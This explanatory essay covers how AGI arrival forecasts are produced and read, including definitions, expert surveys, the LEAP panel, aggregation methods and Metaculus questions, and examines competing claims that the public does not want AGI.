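# Predicting When AGI Will Arrive, and Whether the Public Wants It

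## What is being predicted, and what "little demand" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Researchers, forecasting platforms, modellers and company leaders publish dates for its arrival and often revise them. Critics reply that hardly anyone outside the industry asked for AGI. Both groups use terms that have several incompatible meanings.

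According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) dates from 1997, when the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in an article on automated weapons and the risks of technology. Almost nobody noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities, and "artificial intelligence" by then also covered chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the group settled on it in 2002. The name described an ambition but didn't specify how to test whether it had been achieved. There is still no generally accepted test, as the AGI Society, a research association, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (September 2026).

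### Rival definitions of AGI

The definition that forecasters cite most comes from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test. "Most" lets a system fail at a large minority of tasks and still qualify, and "economically valuable" leaves out whatever nobody pays for. The wording doesn't settle which tasks count, or how many make up "most", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. (Theirs is a report from the research organisation RAND, which language models drafted and the researchers checked and revised.)

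Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, asks for much more. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), transcribes his remarks at Davos in January 2026, where he required every cognitive capability that humans have, "and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, not just prove a conjecture. It would also have to found a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and have the physical skill of elite athletes. A month later in Delhi, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he also asked for consistency, so that a system that wins gold at the mathematics olympiad doesn't get elementary sums wrong when they are phrased oddly.

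An AI could do the paid work of accountants, programmers and translators better than they do without ever having had an original idea about physics. It could well meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but it would certainly not meet Hassabis's. A forecaster using the same evidence for both should therefore give an earlier date under OpenAI's definition than under Hassabis's.

According to Huxiu, François Chollet, who designs AI benchmarks, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, while Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, looks at how much AI speeds up research. Hanna and Bender (2025) report in *The Myth of AGI* that Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to define it as $100 billion in profit. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people who write them. That is a fair description of the profit definition, but it fits Hassabis's less well, since his makes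 his own company's goal harder to reach.

The meaning of AGI has also drifted in two directions. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that economic and benchmark definitions have weakened the original meaning, which was flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Many people also now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level, which this usage conflates. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but general, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived years ago.

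The definition of AGI matters when somebody announces that it has arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither named a definition or a test. Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* quotes Brockman conceding that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Huang had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* gives his working definition as an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

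Even people who share a definition of AGI may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation.

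### Where AI stands in December 2026

Several milestones that forecasters once treated as distant have passed. Mondaq reports that in September OpenAI announced a proof, found by an internal model, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra then formalised and checked the proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Hassabis had already discounted such achievements because he considers posing a great conjecture much harder than solving one. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning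 between moves, according to the AGI Society. Reliability lags behind. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. An AI left to run a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast of AGI is a spread of probability over years, even when a headline gives a single date. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2033 and 75% by the end of 2045. The median date is 2033, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The 25% to 75% range, from the end of 2029 to the end of 2045, holds only half of the probability. A quarter lies before it and a quarter after, and the later quarter includes the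 chance that AGI never comes. If AGI arrived in 2028, or had still not arrived in 2046, that would be little reason to think the forecast was poor.

The median also differs from the most likely year. In the example, the probability rises by about eight percentage points a year until 2029, about six until 2033, and about two from then until 2045. The most likely years therefore come well before the median, and the long, thin tail makes the median later.

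A forecaster's median date for AGI moves later as time passes without AGI, even if the forecaster's view of how hard it is stays the same. Suppose 2029 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 25 percentage points assigned to dates through 2029 are gone, and 75 remain. The new median is the year by which half of those, 37.5 points, have accumulated. On the old scale that is 25 + 37.5 = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2033 and the 75% for 2045. If the probability between those years is spread evenly, the new median is 2039, six years later than the old one.

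A published range can instead describe how much forecasters disagree with one another. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, asked specialists how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower. This spread shows disagreement within the panel and doesn't imply that any one specialist was that unsure.

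Spoken forecasts often give a range without a probability. In January 2026 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036. A few months later, at Stanford, he said "2030 plus or minus a year". The ranges overlap only at 2031, and Marcus presents them as a contradiction. They may be one, but Hassabis may also have changed his mind or used a looser definition the second time. Nobody can tell, because he gave no probability for either range and did not say whether the definition had stayed the same.

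Four kinds of producer supply the dates:

- Surveys put the same questions to many AI researchers or other experts and pool the answers.
- Forecasting platforms collect running predictions from large numbers of participants and reward accuracy, using written conditions (resolution criteria) to decide whether the event has happened.
- Models calculate a date from measured trends, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can finish.
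- Individuals, company leaders among them, give a personal judgement, often with money riding on the answer.

As Sarma and colleagues note, the biggest investors in AI are often also the people who announce the earliest dates for AGI, so AI companies' vast spending is not independent confirmation of those dates. Firms may also spend simply because they fear that a rival will build AGI first.

### Three readings of the claim about demand

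The complaint that nobody wants AGI is at least three years old. Romero (2023) wrote in *Do You Want Artificial General Intelligence?* that AI companies had forgotten to ask that question, and Vox reported the same year, based on a new poll, that Americans generally did not want AGI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a November 2026 post about the head of Anthropic, puts the complaint bluntly: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." The quotation contains one claim about consultation and another about preference, and other critics add a claim about sales. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, since a person may use a chatbot every day, oppose AGI, and never have had a vote on either.

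**People do not want AGI.** This is a claim about stated preference, or what people say when asked. Good evidence for it would be polls of representative samples that explain what AGI is, mention both benefits and risks, and still find majorities against AGI across years and wordings. Majorities in favour would count against the claim, as would answers that change with the wording, since they would suggest that most people have no settled view. Vox conceded that answers about a technology that does not yet exist are hard to interpret. The 2023 poll asked about preventing superintelligence, but Vox treated the result as public opinion on AGI. Someone could welcome an AI as capable as a good colleague and dread one that outthinks everybody. People who want slower or more tightly regulated development may also still want AGI.

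**People do not use or buy what leads to AGI.** The evidence for this reading is behaviour, or revealed demand. In February 2026, Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* argued that the masses had not been won over. It cited a poll in which people overwhelmingly refused to pay extra for AI on their devices, and figures showing that workplace adoption was flat in late 2025. Only the adoption figures measure behaviour, since a refusal in a poll is a stated preference. Cancelled subscriptions, unused features and firms dropping AI tools after a trial would support this reading, while growing paid use and renewals at full price would undermine it.

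It is harder to tell whether such purchases show any demand for AGI itself. Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, argues that they don't, for two reasons. First, people often adopt a technology because they fear falling behind at work, and they often know little about its downsides, so using it is not informed consent. Second, wanting narrow AI, built for one task such as translation, is different from wanting a machine that outperforms humans at everything. The first reason is a good one, but it bears more on consent than on demand, since reluctant customers still help pay for the next model. The distinction in the second is awkward because the chatbots people pay for are not narrow in Samuel's sense, and each improvement makes them more general, so customers can help fund the development of AGI without wanting it.

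Another answer to the critics starts from derived demand, which is demand for a thing as a means to something else. Miessler (2026), in *"Nobody Asked for A.I." Is a Stupid Argument*, replies that nobody asked for penicillin or electricity either. People ask for inventions by complaining about problems, and they have complained for decades about dull jobs, bad customer service and incurable diseases. This refutes the literal claim that a product needs a prior request, but it proves less than Miessler wants, because almost any invention answers some complaint, including the ones that failed. A worker who hates a dull job may want a better job but not a machine that does the dull one for free, even if the employer wants that machine. Strong demand from firms can therefore coexist with strong public opposition.

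**People were never consulted.** *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* (Daily Maverick, 2026) quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris asking "Did they ask us?" and adds that no country held a referendum. This reading is about who decided and by what right, so polls and sales figures cannot settle it. Evidence against it would be a binding decision to go ahead, made by voters, a parliament or a citizens' assembly that also had the power to refuse.

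Company consultations fall short of that standard. Anthropic and a nonprofit partner gathered about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out Claude's values, but Obsolete objects that people in such exercises are asked how they would adjust AGI, never whether it should exist. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from AI laboratories, but he treats the arrival of AGI as settled. Even the ambitious reform proposed in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), a council of 100 randomly selected citizens, would let members choose between rival sets of values for AI models but not reject the models altogether.

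Defenders of the companies reply that elected governments know what the laboratories are building and have let them continue, which is a form of indirect consent, and that the inventors of the printing press and the telegraph asked nobody. Samuel answers the second point by saying that those inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity, and that governments negotiated treaties for technologies that did, such as nuclear and biological weapons. The first reply is stronger where legislators have debated whether to permit AGI than where they have merely not stopped it. In either case, the lack of a vote does not show how people would have voted, so evidence for the second half of Obsolete's sentence, "nor would they if given the chance", has to come from asking them.

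## Surveying AI researchers and expert panels

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed published AI researchers four times. The researchers' median date for machines that can do everything people do has moved from 2061 to 2042. In spring 2026, a newer panel of experts gave a date of 2050 for a milestone that is easier in most respects. These dates depend on whom the organisers ask, what they ask about, how they word the question and how they combine the answers, and some of these choices move the date by decades.

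Expert polls predate AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists several from 2009 onwards, including one that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Their respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by a date between 2040 and 2050. The similarity to the latest survey's 2042 doesn't show that expert opinion stayed the same for twelve years, because Müller and Bostrom asked different people about a different milestone. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged since 2016, which is the main reason to prefer its series.

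### Whom to ask

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone who published at leading research venues in a given year and whose email address it can find. Until 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of people contacted grew to about 20,000. Researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the larger pool doesn't explain why the predicted dates moved so sharply that year.

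According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its December 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies. The results came out in September 2026, so the newest survey in the series shows what researchers thought two years ago.

The frontier companies publish less and less at these venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. A sample with more lab employees would therefore probably have produced an earlier median, though it is less clear that the median would have been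 more accurate. Lab employees have seen models that nobody else has, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job building it.

AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this is normal for a mailing this size and notes that a similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%. A low rate skews the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To limit that difference, AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 each, sends many reminders and describes the subject vaguely (in 2023, as "the future of AI progress").

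It also looked up details of people who did not reply in 2023. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and those who answered expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for this would make the forecast slightly earlier. For example, if half of those invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of the replies instead of 50%, and the correction would be 8% of 11 years, which is less than a year.

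It is harder to check whether respondents are representative in opinion than in geography, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think. Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because of their views, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might account for about 10% of refusals. AI Impacts found that respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as the whole group. This is good evidence that alarmed researchers were not heavily overrepresented, but it concerns only the risk answers, and enthusiasts could still have skewed the predicted dates.

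### Which milestone to ask about

AI Impacts asks some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when full automation of labour will arrive, meaning that the same is true of every occupation. It tells both groups to ignore roles in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

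"Every task" includes wiring a house and operating on a patient, so HLMI requires more than AGI, which covers only cognitive work. Respondents to the HLMI question must also assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so their answers are conditional forecasts, which hold only if that assumption is true. A world war would break the assumption, but respondents have to decide for themselves whether a ban on training large models would. Because the question is about feasibility, expecting the public to shun such machines is not itself a reason to give a later date.

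The respondent numbers below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each date is when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(AI Impacts first reported 2059 for HLMI in 2022. Later changes to its code and data cleaning shifted the figure by a year.)

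The last column is very odd because researchers have consistently predicted full automation more than half a century after HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should come at the same time as HLMI or very soon after. Each respondent answers only one of the two questions, so no individual is contradicting themselves, but random assignment should make the two groups alike.

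Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, offer several explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Only the HLMI question contains the assumption about science. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Those who get the occupation question must first estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated, so they reach the main question with hard cases in mind. Or they may give a date for adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues, who study forecasts for a living, made that mistake when they described full automation as requiring economic deployment, so survey respondents could make it too.

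The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated are some evidence against the explanation based on physical work. The largest group, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences with 77. These researchers were mostly thinking about work like their own rather than physical work such as plumbing.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they entered it. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to go, Grace and colleagues report, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. The method ignores acceleration and covers one specialism at a time, so it can't settle which date is right, but it makes the 2116 date for full automation look like the outlier.

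The 2023 survey produced separate dates for HLMI and full automation, but few works that cite it report both. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined 20 of these works. Seven reported a date for at least one of the milestones. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Researchers expect a looser milestone much sooner. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such a system already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Two thirds of the sample therefore thought AGI had already arrived or expected it by about 2031. Some of the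 gap between this date and 2042 must reflect two more years of progress, and with 103 respondents each percentage point is about one person. But the Cybernews definition doesn't require physical skill, a cost advantage or mastery of every task, and those omissions alone would justify an earlier answer.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format). A respondent with a settled view would describe the same probability curve in either format.

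In 2023, answers to the first version of the question implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while answers to the second implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The raw replies in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same split. When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median respondent said 20 years. When asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%, and the median answer reached 50% only for 40 years.

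Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally to get 2047. The choice of wording affects the forecast more than everything that happened in AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which moved the combined date by 13 years. The direction of that change is much more reliable than the date itself, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in both years. Even the wording that gave the later date in 2023 produced a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the overall forecast of 37 years in 2022.

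### Fitting a curve to each answer

Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts fits a full curve to each person's points so that it can compare people who answered about different years. It uses the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero in the present and climbs smoothly towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set the curve's shape, which is usually too few to fit all three points exactly. AI Impacts therefore chooses the values that minimise the sum of (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's.

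Adamczewski found that this rule can go badly wrong near 0% and 100%. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The squared error is about 0.01, the same as for a curve that shows 60% where the respondent said 50%. But the fitted curve changes the respondent's odds from 9 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, the sum of −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], which penalises such errors much more heavily, and considers flexible curves that run through all three points better still.

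By Adamczewski's informal count, more than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor. But replacing all of them hardly changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the others were acceptable. Readers can reasonably ignore this step, but not the next one.

### Combining the curves

Suppose that three people give these chances that AGI will exist by the start of each year.

| | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
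|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| Cleo | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 27% | 46.7% | 60% |

AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, as in the bottom row. The average is 3.3 percentage points short of 50% in 2045 and rises 13.3 points over the next 15 years. At a steady rate, it reaches 50% after about three and three quarter years, in late 2048. The alternative is to take the middle probability for each year. Here that is always Ben's, so this method gives Ben's median, 2045.

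The two methods also respond differently when someone changes their mind. If Cleo adopts Ben's view, the average reaches 50% in late 2040, eight years earlier than before, while the median curve does not change. The average can therefore shift when only a few people change their forecasts by a lot, while the median can stay the same even if a large minority changes its mind.

Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because Cleo's date for even odds lies far beyond 2060 and may not exist. Real data have the same problem. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for even odds of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. For full automation of labour, the mean was about 784,000 years.

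Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of odds, which turns each probability into odds, multiplies them together and takes the root (the cube root for three people). For 2045 this gives 40%, and the curve reaches 50% in about 2051. The method is very sensitive to extreme answers. If Cleo's 1% for 2035 became 0.1%, the ordinary average would stay at about 27%, but the geometric mean would fall from 13% to 7%. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to the survey because many respondents' curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in a given year, and one such answer can push the combined result to the same extreme.

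Adamczewski's preferred version of the 2023 results uses the median and the flexible curves, and pools answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts' method gives the same probabilities for HLMI by 2031, 2047 and 2110. The 50% year is later in Adamczewski's version almost entirely because it pools the two milestones, since the other changes barely affect that year.

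Pooling is the debatable step. Adamczewski argues that the two questions are one question in different words, and that AI Impacts already merges answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions even though those disagree too. This argument from consistency is good, but 2073 is still not a date that either group of respondents believed in. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is.

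The reanalysis is more useful for showing how much the researchers disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, many researchers gave a chance near zero and many others gave one near 100%, so almost nobody's answer was close to the average. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' published charts shows only how precisely the survey estimated the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion.

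### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts surveys a new list of authors each time, so its results could shift between surveys because different people answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was apparently the first study of its kind to re-survey people from an earlier round. It reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute re-surveys people as standard procedure. Members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer new questions every month and sometimes answer old ones again. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping the full range of beliefs about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts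 on short-run questions. A sample of the public also answers the questions.

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the results. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
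- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Compared with HLMI, this leaves out physical work, forgives failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine be more expensive than the worker. Only the requirement that the system be on sale is stricter. The panel's experts should therefore have given an earlier date than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, and they gave a later one, even though they answered 16 months further into a period of fast progress. The definitions can't explain that. Much of the difference must come from who answered and how the question was put. (A footnote in the same article defines AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no cost limit. For a field like mathematics, the best in the world is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.)

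Panellists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then the year they expected it if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misuse because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. The article's own heading omits this condition, giving a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". With a 0.8 probability that AGI arrives this century, the unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. An unconditional probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 50/80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. Linear interpolation between those dates puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The superforecasters' date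 must also move later, but the article doesn't give the quartiles needed to calculate how much.

The 2057 figure is only approximate. The straight line is a guess about how the probability is spread between 2050 and 2065. More seriously, the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians across the panel and may well come from different people. An expert who gives AGI a 95% chance probably also expects it early, while one who gives it 40% has no unconditional median before 2100. The right method is to combine each panellist's two answers before taking the median, which could give a different year.

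The institute asked when more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, so the panellists weren't strictly forecasting its arrival either. This is a sensible approach because there is no accepted test for AGI, but it means panellists must also predict other people's opinions. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks that colleagues will need four years to admit it should answer 2044. The delay could be long, since many announcements of AGI have already met with disbelief.

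The institute had been criticised over a similar question before. It had asked panellists to imagine the state of AI in 2030 and to say what share of the panel would pick each of several scenarios as the closest match. The average expert's answer for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the probability of that scenario. A critic objected in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, and credited the blogger titotal with pressing the point. The two quantities can differ greatly. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still predict that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid. The institute accepted the correction and reworded the result in both its report and the post to match the original question.

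This objection applies less to the Wave 8 question, which does ask for a probability. The 80% is a forecast, but of whether a majority will agree in a vote.

### Expert in AI, untested at forecasting

Knowing how to build AI is a different skill from predicting when it will reach a given level. Grace and colleagues point out that subject experts have often forecast badly in other fields, that their own respondents have no special training in forecasting, and that people who disagree so widely can't all be near the truth. Nobody can pick out the respondents who are good at predicting when AGI will arrive, because nobody has a track record on it. A forecast for 2042 can't be scored until AGI arrives or 2042 passes. Nearer questions can be scored, and on at least one of them the researchers were much too cautious. In 2023 they gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics,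 such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. About three years later, Mondaq and Common Dreams reported AI proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis.

The superforecasters earned their track record on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so it may not carry over to a question about the 2040s. Their forecast is within three years of the experts', but this is mildly reassuring at best, because both groups were reading the same news.

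Individual errors cancel out in the average only when they are independent, which weakens the usual defence of large surveys. AI researchers train in the same departments and watch the same model releases, and the sharpest change in the AI Impacts series came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. If they have all misjudged how much such releases reveal about the distance to human level, surveying 20,000 of them instead of 2,000 won't correct the error.

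Grace replies that governments already rely on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it, and that the guesses of many informed people are usually better than those of whoever is in charge. But AI Impacts says that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates and not act on the exact numbers. This advice seems right. Although the surveys are a strong reason to treat human-level AI within twenty years as a real possibility, they hardly justify planning for 2042 instead of 2035 or 2055.

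## Reading forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Surveys of AI researchers come out every year or two, and most of their answers can't be scored for decades. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets update all the time and set out in writing what would count as AGI. The best-known conditions include assembling a model car. These platforms and markets also reward people for being right, but the reward for forecasting AGI well is close to nothing.

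### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus is an online platform founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Its users enter a probability or, for questions about dates, a probability curve. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, the median of the users' forecasts, with recent forecasts counting for more.

Suppose three users put the chance of AGI by 2031 at 20%, 35% and 60%. The plain median is 35%. Now suppose the old 20% forecast has a weight of 1, the 35% forecast a weight of 2, and the new 60% forecast a weight of 4 (these weights are invented). The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of weights passes half of 7, or 3.5. The total is 1 after the lowest forecast, 3 after the middle one and 7 after the highest, so the weighted median is 60%. A burst of activity after a big model release can therefore move the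 prediction even if most users haven't updated their forecasts.

The Community Prediction is a median, so it obscures minority views. In August 2025 it gave only a 1.4% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199 or never. Even if a fifth of the users had been certain that AGI was impossible, that figure would have been barely higher.

The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. For a date, it uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve on the day of the event. With a logarithmic score, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe, as an example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows. On the site's Baseline scale, where a 50% forecast earns 0, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 80% can expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28 points. If they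 exaggerate to 90%, they would gain 85 or lose 232, and their expected score falls to about 21.

### Why distant questions reward accuracy weakly

Metaculus averages each score over the whole period the question was due to stay open. If the event happens early, the remaining days count as zero. This rule matters for questions that can resolve early only as Yes, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, users could improve their scores by entering nearly 100% at the start, whatever they believed, and lowering it as the deadline approached.

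The rule greatly reduces the scores people can earn on AGI questions. Metaculus opened its question on general AI in August 2020 and plans to close it in December 2199, 179 years later. If general AI arrives in November 2030, someone who started forecasting in December 2026 would have had a forecast standing for just under four years, or 2.2% of the period. The highest possible Baseline score on a date question is 183, so even a perfect forecast over those four years would earn about 4 points. A perfect forecast from the first day would earn about 10. The median score on questions of this type is 14, so an ordinary forecast of next month's inflation figure can easily earn more than a perfect forecast about AGI.

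About 1,900 people on Metaculus have forecast when general AI will arrive, presumably out of interest. But they have little reason to keep their forecasts up to date, and they have never had any feedback on this question. Metaculus can identify its best forecasters only from questions that have resolved, and most of those are short-term.

### What the two AGI questions require

The older question concerns "weakly general" AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

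- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
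- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The "general" question asks for much more:

- a reliable pass in a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can exchange text, images and audio and the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine
- enough robotic skill to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable hardware
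- average accuracy of at least 90% on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many academic subjects
- a correct first attempt on at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another benchmark from Hendrycks and colleagues.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its answers or name the car parts as it fits them. The question can resolve through a demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

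The question's wording has changed at least once. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the question, also requires at least 75% accuracy in every subject of the dataset. That clause is missing from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page.

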